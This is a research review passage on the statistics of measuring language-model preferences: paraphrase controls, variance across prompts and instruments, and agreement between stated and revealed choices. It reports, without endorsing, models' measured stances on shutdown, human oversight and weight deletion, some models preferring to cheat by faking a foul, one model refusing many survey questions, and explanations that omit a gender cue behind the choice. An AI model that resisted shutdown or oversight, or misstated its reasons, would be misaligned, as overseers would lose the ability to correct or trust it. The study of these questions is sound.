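The 25 versions make it unlikely that a result depends on one particular number or profession. Knipper and colleagues also tried each question at five levels of detail. More detail usually reduced bias, but the detailed prompts added facts or asked for objective and accurate answers, so they were not neutral rewordings. The researchers did not test typos, harmless paraphrases or reversed options.

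Without such a test, the percentages are hard to interpret. If one of two answers counts as biased, a model that guessed at random would look biased half the time. One of their framing examples is a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as a framing bias, because that surgeon's patients die more often. But a model that always chose the second option, or the larger number, would give the same answer.

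A better test would also describe the first surgeon as having an 89% success rate and the second a 17% mortality rate, and show each version in both orders. If the model's choice followed the positive description through all four prompts, framing would be the best explanation. (This question does have a right answer, unlike most of those considered here.)

Some answers that count as biased are reasonable. In another example, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist, and one wears overalls while the other wears a shirt and dress pants. Knipper and colleagues treat the two as equally likely to be the therapist, so they count picking the person in dress pants as bias. But overalls are evidence that someone is an electrician.

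### A wording that should change the answer

Stable answers are weaker evidence of real preferences if nothing could have changed them. A model that always picked the film whose title came first in the alphabet would give the same ranking under almost any wording. A positive control checks for this by using a prompt that ought to change the answers. If they stay the same, the model is probably ignoring the question.

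Jee and Shaw included a control that changed only the form of the question in their film study and decided what would count as passing before they analysed the results. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Test | Standard set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same comparison ten times at a temperature of 0 | At least 95% agreement | 95.9% to 100% |
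| Five separate runs with one wording | Correlation above 0.80 | 0.831 to 0.925 |
| "Prefer", "like more" and "closer to your taste" | Correlation above 0.80 | 0.843 to 0.884 |
| Recommending a film to a general audience | A different ranking | About 0.26 to 0.31 |

The top two rows cover all eight models, and the other rows cover the four larger ones. Setting the standards before seeing the results matters because 0.80 is a convention, and a researcher who saw a correlation of 0.76 might be tempted to lower the standard to 0.75.

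The correlations in the second and third rows can be roughly compared because each run and each new wording used 4,000 comparisons. Changing "prefer" to "like more" seems to have changed the ranking only slightly more than repeating the original question did. The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence, since a model's answers to any repeated question vary little at a temperature of 0.

The recommendation prompt changed the ranking, as expected, so the models weren't ignoring the wording. But Jee and Shaw used only one wording for the recommendations, so their result doesn't show whether the recommendations were stable. A correlation of 0.3 could mean that the models have a second consistent ranking for general audiences, or that their recommendations are erratic. Testing a second recommendation prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

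The test also doesn't establish what the three preference wordings measure. A film's IMDb rating predicted its place in the models' rankings better than any other factor in the study. The models may have interpreted all three questions as being about which film has the better reputation. Their answers would then agree across the wordings even if none of the wordings measured taste. Jee and Shaw randomised the order of the films but don't report how often the models chose the first one.

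Questions with an obvious answer can also serve as a positive control. In the easy cases from Scherrer and colleagues, most models chose the action that people preferred, which suggests that they understood the format. In one of the exceptions, a basketball player could pretend to be fouled, and at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred cheating. Perhaps these models understood the question but considered faking a foul part of the game.

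### When a paraphrase asks a different question

All of these methods assume that changing the form of the question leaves its meaning intact. That assumption is fairly safe for typos and option order but much less so for paraphrases, which are most like the changes real users make.

"Put first" can reasonably be taken as an instruction to sort names alphabetically, as an office worker would when filing Margaret before Olivia. Gemini 2.5 Flash's alphabetical answers to that paraphrase may therefore be a correct response to the instruction, even though in a table of results they look like an artefact that overrode the model's preference.

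Some of the pairs that Tjuatja and colleagues wrote have a similar problem. One question asks whether it is acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how people respond to public displays. Its partner asks whether to forbid companies from using the technology to track employees' attendance. Someone could accept the first use and want to ban the second without being influenced by the word "forbid".

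A bad paraphrase distorts the average more when there are fewer other wordings. Suppose a model chooses Olivia 70% of the time under every good wording, but 10% of the time under one that it reads as a request to sort. With 50 wordings, the average is still 68.8%. With three, it falls to 50%, and a clear preference looks like indifference. A small set of carefully chosen wordings therefore needs more checking than a large one. But a large set can also give a misleading average if the model misreads many of the wordings in the same way, as could happen if a language model wrote them all.

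A researcher can check whether a model interprets a paraphrase as a question about preference by using it to ask about someone whose preference is stated in the prompt. The prompt could say that Sam prefers the name Olivia to Margaret, then ask which name Sam would put first. If the model answers "Margaret", it is treating the question as one about alphabetical order. A wording that fails this test on many pairs should not be in the set of paraphrases. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the model might interpret a question about Sam differently from one about itself.

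People can also judge whether two wordings mean the same thing, as long as they do so before seeing the results. Dropping a wording because its answers disagree with the rest would be circular, since the remaining wordings would then be bound to agree. Reasonable judges will still differ over pairs such as "prefer" and "closer to your taste". A person may prefer to watch a comedy tonight and still think a slow drama is closer to her taste. If researchers publish the results for each wording, a reader who rejects one can work out the average without it.

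## What repeated sampling can and cannot establish

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 times, in exactly the same words, whether it prefers Olivia or Margaret, and it picks Olivia 600 times. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the model almost certainly picks Olivia between 55% and 65% of the time under that prompt. Asking another 10,000 times would narrow that range but still wouldn't show what the model would do with a paraphrase.

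### One prompt or fifty

The researcher is usually interested in the behavioural prior, which is an average over many prompts. Suppose she draws $P$ prompts at random from the prompt population and asks each one $R$ times. The variance of her average is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{PR}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much the model's choice probability differs from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}$ measures how much individual answers to the same prompt vary. Extra repeats shrink only the second term, so shrinking the first requires more prompts.

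Say the model picks Olivia 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between prompts. The prompt variance is then $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. A single answer, counted as 1 for Olivia and 0 for Margaret, has a total variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, which leaves 0.2175 for sampling. These are some ways to spend 1,000 calls:

| Prompts | Draws from each | Standard error |
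|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.151 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.026 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.015 |

With one prompt, the true standard error is about ten times the 0.015 the researcher would calculate from her counts, because she can't tell from the counts how unusual the prompt is. Using fifty prompts reduces the error to 0.026 for the same number of calls. A thousand prompts would reduce it further, but someone would have to write 1,000 wordings of the same question.

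The formula holds only if the prompts are a random sample of the population. A language model produced Blumer and colleagues' 50 wordings by paraphrasing one seed question, so they are probably more alike than 50 questions from real users would be. A standard error based on them applies to the population of similar sentences, and the error for users' own questions could be much larger. If a researcher cares only about those 50 wordings, sampling noise is her only source of error, because she has already asked all of them.

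*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that more data can make confidence intervals less reliable. Messing had language models judge matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. He then calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge with one prompt and checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of a single judge and prompt.

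Some published benchmarks have the same flaw. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well models work at a computer's command line, and the intervals on its leaderboard reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, these intervals do not overlap. When Messing allowed for differences between tasks and between the software set-ups that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. He advises readers to treat an interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

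### Temperature zero and token probabilities

At temperature zero, a model picks the most likely token at every step. A model that gives the name "Olivia" a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% will both answer "Olivia" every time. A thousand identical answers at temperature zero therefore show which name is more likely but not by how much, and they carry little more information than one answer.

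If the model reasons in writing before it answers, temperature zero may not even show the answer it would give most often. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model opens its reasoning with a remark about modern names 30% of the time, and that this always leads it to pick Olivia. Its other openings each have a chance below 10% and all lead to Margaret, so it picks Margaret 70% of the time. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely opening and picks Olivia.

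Some systems let researchers read token probabilities directly. This can replace sampling if the model answers immediately and one token settles the answer, such as "A" or "B", because a single call then shows whether the chance is 51% or 99%. Researchers have to add up the probabilities of each answer's variants, such as "A" with and without a space before it. For longer answers, they have to multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens. If the model reasons first, the probability of the final letter applies only to the reasoning it has just written, so researchers still have to sample the reasoning many times.

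Even when token probabilities work perfectly, they remove only the sampling term from the formula. In the example above, the standard error falls from 0.151 to 0.150 for one prompt and from 0.026 to 0.021 for 50 prompts.

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, on arithmetic puzzles, science problems and sonnet writing. It used three methods that break a task into several steps, at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, with 30 runs per set-up. In two of the nine combinations of method and task, the scores never varied. In the other seven, they varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more.

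Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that the random draw of tokens doesn't explain the variation. They suggest several other causes, such as providers processing many users' requests together in batches, but did not test them. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that explains why batching could matter. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is ahead, and the rest of the model's output may change too.

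Another possible cause is randomness in the multi-step methods themselves, so these results are only weak evidence about one-word choices. Jee and Shaw's film comparisons are closer to the usual preference experiment, and the models in them nearly always repeated their answers at temperature zero. The occasional changes probably come from nearly tied pairs. But the answers at temperature zero are not draws from the model's normal answer distribution, so researchers can't use the changes to estimate how strongly a model leans toward one option.

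### Twenty thousand choices per model

Blumer and colleagues spread their model calls over many prompts and pairs. They arranged 200 numbers below 1,000, 200 common first names and 199 invented city names in separate random circles, and paired each item with both its neighbours. They asked about the 200 pairs once in each order under each of 50 wordings, which makes 20,000 comparisons per model for each set. Five models compared the numbers and names, and four of them also compared the cities.

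The researchers tested 29 features that might attract a model. These are some of the results, with the range across models:

| Option | Share of comparisons won | Models with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| The larger number | 70–79% | 5 of 5 |
| A prime number | 60–73% | 3 of 5 |
| The name more common among babies born in 2020 | 65–75% | 5 of 5 |
| The name less common among babies born in 1960 | 58–66% | 5 of 5 |
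| A name that starts with a vowel | 60–76% | 4 of 5 |
| The name with more soft, "bouba"-like letters | 53–62% | 3 of 5 |
| The shorter city name | 57–61% | 2 of 4 |

The soft-sounding letters that gave the paper its title have one of the weaker effects. The tendency to pick larger numbers is the most consistent, although some of it may come from the wordings. All 50 wordings were originally questions about names, and the researchers replaced "names" with "numbers". One asks which has "a greater intrinsic value", which is a matter of taste for names but could lead a model to pick the larger of two numbers.

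When testing for significance, Blumer and colleagues counted each pair of names once rather than counting all 100 answers about it. A hundred answers about Olivia and Margaret still concern only two names, however varied the wording of the prompts. If a model chose Olivia because of the name's spelling, all 100 answers could be mistaken for evidence that it prefers recent names. Treating all 20,000 comparisons as independent would make the standard errors up to ten times smaller.

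They also built a baseline by shuffling the items into a random order, treating that order as the model's true ranking, and using it to decide all 200 pairs. They did this 25,000 times and recorded how often each feature won. Some features did well by luck, particularly those that differed in only a few pairs. For example, only 6% of the pairs differed in their share of rare letters, such as Q and X, and in three of the random rankings the name with more rare letters won 33%, 42% and 50% of the time. In the models' real choices, the larger number won more often than this luck would explain.

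The baseline can't separate overlapping features, such as popularity in 2020 and in 2000, so the researchers also made minimal pairs. The name more common in 2020 won these comparisons 75% to 86% of the time, a stronger lean than in the original pairs.

The minimal pairs reversed the result for round numbers. In the original comparisons, multiples of ten won between 37% and 52% of the time, and two models appeared to avoid them. In the minimal pairs, which held features such as primality and digit sum steady, multiples of ten won 81% to 85% of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that the models tended to favour primes and numbers with a high digit sum, while a multiple of ten is never prime and its last digit adds nothing to the sum. Blumer and colleagues list this among several preferences that stay the same under both methods, but it changes direction. Repeating the original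 comparisons a million times would only have given a more precise estimate of the misleading figure.

Consistent answers can mislead in a similar way. In an earlier set of comparisons, the researchers put the items in the order that best fitted the model's choices and counted how many choices went against that order. Only 0.2% went against it when they asked which number the model would "put first", compared with a third when they asked which number it "personally" fancied. A researcher looking for the most reliable prompt would choose the "put first" wording, even though it is the one most likely to make the model sort the numbers instead of stating a preference. When the researchers took the majority vote over all 50 prompts for each comparison, the votes went against their own best-fitting order in 7% of comparisons for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers.

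Some biases held across the wordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the list of invented cities itself, in runs of similar names such as Springdale, Summerwind and Autumnwood. When it later compared the cities, it favoured names from mythology and the ancient world under nearly all 50 prompts, and disfavoured names based on medieval trades or chess. Random groupings of the same cities showed no such pattern.

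### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Blumer and colleagues divided the variation in the answers into parts due to the prompt, the pair and a remainder that they label sampling or residual noise. Over 14 combinations of model and subject, the prompt accounted for 1% to 20%, the pair for 3% to 43%, and the remainder for 51% to 92%. The prompt's share was larger than the pair's in only four combinations, three of which involved numbers.

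For each combination, the paper reports a test of whether the prompts differed by more than sampling noise would explain. Nine of the 14 tests had p-values below 0.001, which is strong evidence that prompts matter in most combinations. The paper overstates this by saying that "nearly all" of them reached that level. Three more had p-values between 0.007 and 0.015, which wouldn't survive a standard correction for running 14 tests. The other two, both for Gemini 3 Flash, on numbers and on names, were not significant, but this doesn't show that the wording has no effect on that model.

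The size of the variances suggests that this breakdown is about position rather than which name wins. For Gemini 3 Flash and names, the three parts total 0.037. The name more common in 2020 won 75% of that model's comparisons, so a breakdown of which name won would total at least 0.06, even after averaging over the two orders.

A total of 0.037 makes more sense if the researchers were measuring how often the first-listed name won. A model that picks Olivia in both orders scores exactly half on that measure, as does one that always picks Margaret, so content preferences add almost nothing to the variance. If so, the small share for pairs doesn't show that the models have weak preferences between names. Separate tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash give better evidence that wording affects content preferences. Blumer and colleagues tested 21 combinations of subject and feature, and in all of them the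 win rates varied more between prompts than chance would explain.

### What the "noise" contains

The remainder is the largest part of the breakdown and the hardest to interpret, because it combines sampling noise with the interaction between prompt and pair. Blumer and colleagues asked each question once per pair, prompt and order, so they can't tell whether a surprising answer was a random draw or the model's regular response to that pair under that wording.

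In an extreme case, the remainder could contain no sampling noise at all. Suppose a model always gives these answers:

| Wording | Olivia or Margaret | Emma or Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| "Which do you prefer?" | Olivia | Ruth |
| "Which is more appealing?" | Margaret | Emma |

With each wording, the model picks the recent name in one pair and the older name in the other, so neither wording favours recent names overall. Within each pair, the model picks the recent name under one wording and the older name under the other, so it favours neither name overall. All the variation would therefore count as noise in the breakdown, even though the model would give the same four answers every time.

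Much of the real remainder may be of this kind. Lowering the temperature barely changed the biases in names, perhaps because there was little sampling noise to begin with.

Asking each question a second time would separate sampling variance from interaction. If the two answers disagree in a share $d$ of cases, the average sampling variance is $d/2$, and the rest of the unexplained variance is interaction. Repeating a random tenth of the 20,000 comparisons would give a good estimate.

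Haase and colleagues asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, under 10 prompts, and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt. An automated system scored the ideas for originality. The model accounted for 41% of the variation in scores, the prompt for 36%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences among a model's repeated answers to the same prompt for 11%. With only one answer per combination, the last two would have been combined into a single "noise" term of 23%, even though more than half of it was a stable difference in how models respond to particular prompts.

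The shares also depended heavily on what the researchers measured. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% of the variation and repeated sampling for 34%. Neither set of figures applies directly to preferences. Several of the prompts were meant to change the answers, for example by giving the model a creative persona, so the 36% does not estimate the effect of harmless rewording.

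### Dividing a fixed budget

Most studies want to generalise to new items as well as new prompts. Messing adapts a method from educational testing, where researchers have long had to decide how many questions and examiners they can afford. They first run a small pilot in which every item appears with every prompt, several times, and use it to estimate each source of variance. They then calculate the error that other designs would have. For one model at one temperature, with $N$ items, $P$ prompts and $R$ repeats, a simplified version of his formula is

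$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{prompt}}}{NP} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{NPR}$$

The last term is divided by $NPR$, the total number of calls, so for a fixed number of calls it is the same however the researcher divides them among items, prompts and repeats. The other terms shrink only with more items or more prompts. For estimating an average, a repeat is therefore never better than a call with a new item or a new prompt.

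For example, suppose a model picks the more recent of two names 64% of the time. The variance is 0.04 for pairs, 0.01 for prompts, 0.03 for their interaction and 0.15 for sampling. With 1,000 calls, the standard errors would be:

| Pairs | Prompts | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.101 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 0.038 |

A thousand pairs under one prompt give almost as large a standard error as ten pairs with a hundred repeats, because the error can't fall below 0.1 with a single prompt. The best design in the table balances pairs and prompts. If the researcher has 1,000 pairs, she can do better by assigning each pair one of 50 prompts, with 20 pairs per prompt. This lowers the standard error to about 0.020, but she can't see how the wording affects any one pair.

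Messing tested the approach on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability. Because the exam has an answer key, he could check each estimate against the model's real accuracy. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and differences between prompts for under 3%. Asking each question three times under one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the pilot-based design. Asking each question once did better until the questions ran out. The pilot-based design then used new prompts, and with larger budgets its error was about half that of the one-prompt design.

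These shares will not carry over to preferences, where prompts probably matter more because no correct answer constrains the choices. A single prompt can also change the shares greatly. Messing wrote a fifth wording for the exam that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ended before reaching an answer. He excluded it because it wasn't the same request as the others. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

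Repeats still have two uses. They are the only way to separate sampling noise from interaction, so a pilot needs some. They also help when only a few wordings are equivalent, because a researcher who has used all of those and has no more items can only collect more data by repeating prompts.

### Letting a model see its earlier answers

All these designs ask each question in a fresh conversation, so the model can't know what it answered before. *B-score* compares answers of this kind with answers from one long conversation, in which the researchers asked the same question 30 times in a row and the model could see its earlier replies. They shuffled the order of the options each time. For an answer $a$, the score is

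$$B(a) = P_{\text{single}}(a) - P_{\text{multi}}(a)$$

Here $P_{\text{single}}(a)$ is the share of the 30 separate conversations in which the model gave answer $a$, and $P_{\text{multi}}(a)$ is the share of the 30 turns in the long conversation in which it did. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random digit, it answered 7 in 70% of the separate conversations. In the long conversation it gave the ten digits almost equally often, so the share of 7s fell to about 10%, and 7 had a score of about 0.6.

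The researchers wrote 36 questions of four kinds and repeated the procedure ten times with eight models, all of them now old. These are the average shares of GPT-4o's most common answer:

| Kind of question | Example | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | A random digit | 77% | 29% |
| Opinion | The digit it prefers | 89% | 68% |
| Hard fact | The 50th decimal digit of pi | 68% | 39% |
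| Easy fact | The only even prime | Nearly always the same | Nearly always the same |

If a bias falls in the long conversation, the researchers infer that the model corrects it once it can see its earlier answers. They interpret no change as a likely sign of a genuine preference. For instance, GPT-4o always voted for Biden over Trump in an imaginary election, both in separate conversations and in the long one, and they take this to be a real opinion. When they asked it to choose between the two men at random, it favoured Biden in separate conversations but split its answers about evenly in the long one.

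This interpretation is plausible for random choices. A model that has output 7 five times can detect that the list doesn't look random and pick another digit. The drop in bias shows that GPT-4o can produce a balanced list, but it doesn't rule out a real bias towards 7. Someone who opens a new conversation and asks for one random digit will still usually get a 7.

For opinions, a fall is harder to interpret. A person asked for her favourite digit 30 times in a row might start naming others out of boredom, or because she assumed the questioner didn't like her first answer. A model trained on human conversation could respond the same way. The easy facts are a useful control because they show that repetition alone doesn't make GPT-4o abandon an answer it is confident in. But its answers to hard facts also fell, which suggests that a fall may only mean the model is uncertain. If so, the drop from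 89% to 68% would suggest that many of its opinions are weak rather than artefacts.

A score of zero is ambiguous too. Suppose a model picks Olivia in 70% of separate conversations, and in a long conversation always repeats its first answer. In seven out of ten long conversations it says "Olivia" 30 times, and in the other three it says "Margaret" 30 times. Olivia's average share is 70% in both settings, so her score is zero. But this result shows only that the model repeats its first answer. A score of zero would be just as likely whether that answer came from a preference or from the wording of the question.

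Researchers could separate these possibilities by writing the history themselves. They could show the model one conversation in which it had supposedly said "Olivia" 20 times, and another in which it had supposedly said "Margaret" 20 times. A model that tends to vary its answers would choose the repeated name less often, and a model that tends to copy itself would choose it more often. If the model chose Olivia more often than Margaret after both histories, neither habit could explain the difference. Researchers would still need to repeat the test with many wordings, because a long conversation built on one question is evidence about only that question.

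## Whether different measurements agree, and whether preferences guide action

Rewording a forced choice 50 times still tests a model with only one method. If the model prefers the name Olivia to Margaret, it should also rate Olivia higher out of 100, and it might name a heroine Olivia when a user asks for a story. Forced choices, ratings and stories are different methods of measuring preferences, so a bias that appears in all three is unlikely to come from a quirk of one method.

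### What counts as a valid measurement

Four kinds of validity that Alexander and Kling borrow from survey economics apply to most research on preferences:

- Content validity means that a question is clear and asks what the researcher intends. The "put first" paraphrase of the question about names lacks it.
- Theoretical validity means that answers change when they should, in the right direction, and otherwise stay put.
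- Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree.
- Criterion validity means that answers match something closer to the truth. For people, this could be what they pay when the money is real. For a model, it is what the model does when it acts.

A model could pass every theoretical test and still act against its answers, so only criterion validity, the match between answers and behavior, is direct evidence that a preference guides action. The economists' water quality survey did not test this match, because a model never pays the tax.

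### Advice on cleaner water

The survey combined three sizes of clean-up with three areas: the household's own watershed (the land that drains into its river), a distant watershed of the same size, and a region about 25 times larger that contained the home. The models advised households with incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000, and voted ten times at each of ten tax levels. The economists valued each policy at the lowest tax at which it won fewer than half the votes.

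Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the price test because it always voted yes. GPT-4o mini did little better, and 87% of its votes were yes at a price of $3,000 a year and an income of $75,000. At the same price and income, the share fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were in between. They responded to the price for the distant watershed but voted yes at almost any price for the household's own watershed.

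The economists then tested scope by checking whether each model valued a policy at least as highly as a smaller one it contains. Nearly every model valued a bigger clean-up of the same area at least as highly as a smaller one. But in five of eight comparisons, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 valued cleaning up the region less than cleaning up only the local watershed inside it. For one clean-up, Sonnet 4.5 estimated a value of $919 for the region and $1,620 for the local watershed for a household earning $35,000. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that the economists could score.

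In 69 comparisons, the value models placed on a policy never fell as household income rose, but this test was easy to pass. Many models voted yes at the highest tax for households earning $200,000, so the economists could tell only that these models valued the policy at more than $3,000. Any lower value for a poorer household then counted as a pass.

The models were advising a household, not stating their own preferences. Alexander and Kling chose this set-up because an adviser who recommends paying more for less has made a mistake, whereas a survey respondent might just have odd tastes. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a model advises than of whether it prefers cleaner rivers.

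The economists also plan to reverse the order of "No" and "Yes" on the ballot. A habit of choosing the second option, "Yes", would mostly raise the estimated values for Sonnet 5 and Terra, but it could explain the whole result for Haiku.

### When a vote and a price disagree

The highest taxes that Haiku and GPT-4o mini recommended contradicted their votes. When asked for the most a household earning $100,000 should pay, GPT-4o mini gave median answers between $400 and $1,200, but it usually voted for a $3,000 tax on behalf of a household that earned less. Answers to the open question were also unstable, rising by a factor of 2.8 for Haiku and 2.3 for GPT-4o when the models could reason before naming a figure.

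The economists put the open question only to the four older models, so nobody knows whether Sonnet 5 and Terra would give the same answer in both formats. Sonnet 5's values were about four times as high as those from a survey of real households, and Terra's were about six times as high. They also rose faster with income. Between $35,000 and $75,000, a 1% rise in income came with a 1% to 2.2% rise in the value of a policy, while surveys of people usually find well under 1%. At 2%, a household earning $75,000 would value the same river more than four times as highly as one earning $35,000.

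The models' disagreement with people shows that a model can pass the tests of price and scope with any of a wide range of values for the water. It doesn't prove the models wrong, since the survey respondents might have undervalued the water.

### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

AI welfare researchers face the same problem when they measure models' preferences about outcomes that affect the models themselves. Their studies use different models, outcomes and methods, so it is hard to tell why the results conflict. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the measurement method.

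He chose 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. He presented them to eight models through five instruments, and repeated each measurement five times:

- The model chooses between two outcomes, in the wording that Mazeika and colleagues used.
- The model collects points from an option that also carries a cost, and the cost rises in numbered steps until the model gives up the points.
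- The same test describes the cost in words instead of numbers.
- The model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.
- The model predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose.

The scores came in different units, so Hung put them on a common scale for each model and instrument. He then divided their variance into components, much as Messing did for prompts and exam questions. Two of the components concern differences between models. Suppose one model accepts human oversight more readily than another. If the difference appears with every instrument, it belongs to a component with a variance of 0.028. If it appears with forced choice but not with points, it belongs to a component with a variance of 0.196. The share that depends on the instrument is

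$$\frac{0.196}{0.196 + 0.028} \approx 87.6\%$$

Random error could produce some of this disagreement even if every instrument measured the same preference. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model had one fixed ranking of the outcomes. The share averaged 27.8% and was below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations. The share in the real data was higher than in any of the simulations.

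### New instruments help more than repeats

Hung also calculated a generalisability coefficient, which estimates how much of the measured difference between models' rankings would recur with a fresh set of instruments and repeats. With $I$ instruments and $R$ repeats of each, it is

$$G = \frac{0.028}{0.028 + \dfrac{0.196}{I} + \dfrac{0.328}{IR}}$$

The 0.328 is the variance between repeats and, as in the earlier formula for prompts, more repeats reduce only that term. These are some of the results:

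| Instruments | Repeats of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.516 |

Using ten instruments once each gives a coefficient three times as high as using one instrument ten times. Repeating a single instrument, however many times, could not raise the coefficient above about 0.12. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would require about 38 instruments with five repeats each.

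That projection assumes that the new instruments would differ from one another about as much as his five do, and some of his barely differ. Averaged over the models, the outcome scores from forced choice and predicted choice correlated at 0.99, and those from the two points tests correlated at 0.86. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numbered version of the points test and at −0.29 with the version in words. Adding a sixth instrument that closely resembled forced choice would make the results look more consistent without testing much.

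The coefficient also varied with the outcome. For human oversight it was 0.89, so differences between models on that subject would probably recur with other instruments. It was zero for four outcomes: deletion of the model's weights (the learned numbers it runs on), a cut in computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and loss of memory. The coefficient would be zero if all the models objected to deletion about equally, so this result doesn't show that they were indifferent to it.

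### What Hung's result leaves uncertain

Hung wrote the paper alone during a research sprint and collected the answers in 102 minutes. His method needs a score for every combination, so he had to drop three of the eight models that had missing scores. One was Claude Opus 4.8, which refused many questions and gave an exchange rate of exactly zero on every trade Hung could score, leaving no ranking to analyse. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave a rate of zero 96% of the time, but Hung kept it in the analysis, so its ranking on that instrument is based on very few informative answers.

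The points test in words may also be scored backwards. Hung scored every instrument so that a higher number meant more willingness to accept an outcome, and he expected all the correlations to be positive. Both negative correlations involve this test, for which he had to write the favourable wording himself. He checked the scoring direction beforehand but can't rule out an error. An error would matter less for the main result, because removing any single instrument, including this one, leaves the share between 81% and 93%.

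A more basic difficulty is that the instruments may measure different things. Suppose a woman would rather have a noisy neighbour than lose her job. In a test with points, the noise might rise to drilling at 3 a.m., while the threat to her job rises only from a 1% chance to a 5% chance. She might give up points sooner to avoid the noise without contradicting her choice. In Hung's verbal test, the steps for four outcomes varied things such as probability or delay instead of intensity. Without those four outcomes, the share that depended on the instrument fell to 77.7%, still far above the simulated range.

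### The ranking that models share

The 87.6% figure concerns only the ways in which models differ. It does not mean that instruments determine nearly everything about a model's preferences. If every model prefers engaging work to repetitive work under every instrument, that shared preference counts in neither part of the fraction. The five remaining models were similar, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95 when Hung averaged their scores over the instruments. Similar models are hard to tell apart, as they were for Nguyen and Ahmad with cultural values.

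Hung doesn't report how stable the shared ranking is, but his components allow a rough estimate. The variance between outcomes that all models and instruments share is 0.188, and the variance that depends on the instrument but not on the model is 0.312. Over five instruments, these two components give

$$\frac{0.188}{0.188 + 0.312/5} \approx 0.75$$

The remaining components lower this to about 0.71. Both figures are about twice the 0.348 for differences between models. A researcher could therefore be more confident about what these models tend to prefer than about whether one model prefers something more than another does.

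Even 0.75 is probably too high a forecast for entirely new instruments, because much of the agreement behind it comes from the two pairs of near-duplicate instruments. Forced choice and the tests with points gave unrelated rankings of the outcomes even after Hung averaged over the models, so the shared ranking doesn't hold across all methods.

### Principles and particular cases

Researchers also compare a model's general statements about its preferences with its choices in particular cases. Economists call these stated and revealed preferences. The terms fit people better than models, because a person's revealed preferences usually come from real purchases or actions, while in much of the research on models both kinds come from answers to hypothetical questions.

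*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and then described situations in which the same principles applied. It measured the gap between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices followed that principle. A model that endorsed a principle 90% of the time and followed it 50% of the time would have a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

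These gaps partly reflect chance, because they are absolute differences, so random variation doesn't average out to zero. The share of heads in two sets of ten tosses of the same coin differs by 0.18 on average. Some of the gaps also come from comparing different questions. GPT-4.1 answered that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, and it chose to swerve a car to do so. When swerving would kill two people, it kept the car straight. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from its principle, but its earlier answer covered sacrificing only one life.

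Their dating example is better evidence of an influence the model didn't state. When GPT-4.1 was told it was Peter, it chose the more attractive partner over the one with the higher income. When it was told it was Kate, with the same looks and salary, it chose the partner with the higher income. Asked to explain the second choice, it cited compatibility and didn't mention gender. It may have been guessing what a typical Kate would want, so the example is stronger evidence about its explanations than about its own tastes.

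Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, although it did choose in particular cases. In *Mind the Gap*, 24 models could answer that they had no preference or that it depended, and they did so for between 48.2% and 100% of the general questions. Many of the principles that researchers attribute to models may therefore exist only because the models had to pick one. "It depends" can also be the best answer to a general question, and a model that gives it doesn't contradict itself by choosing in a particular case.

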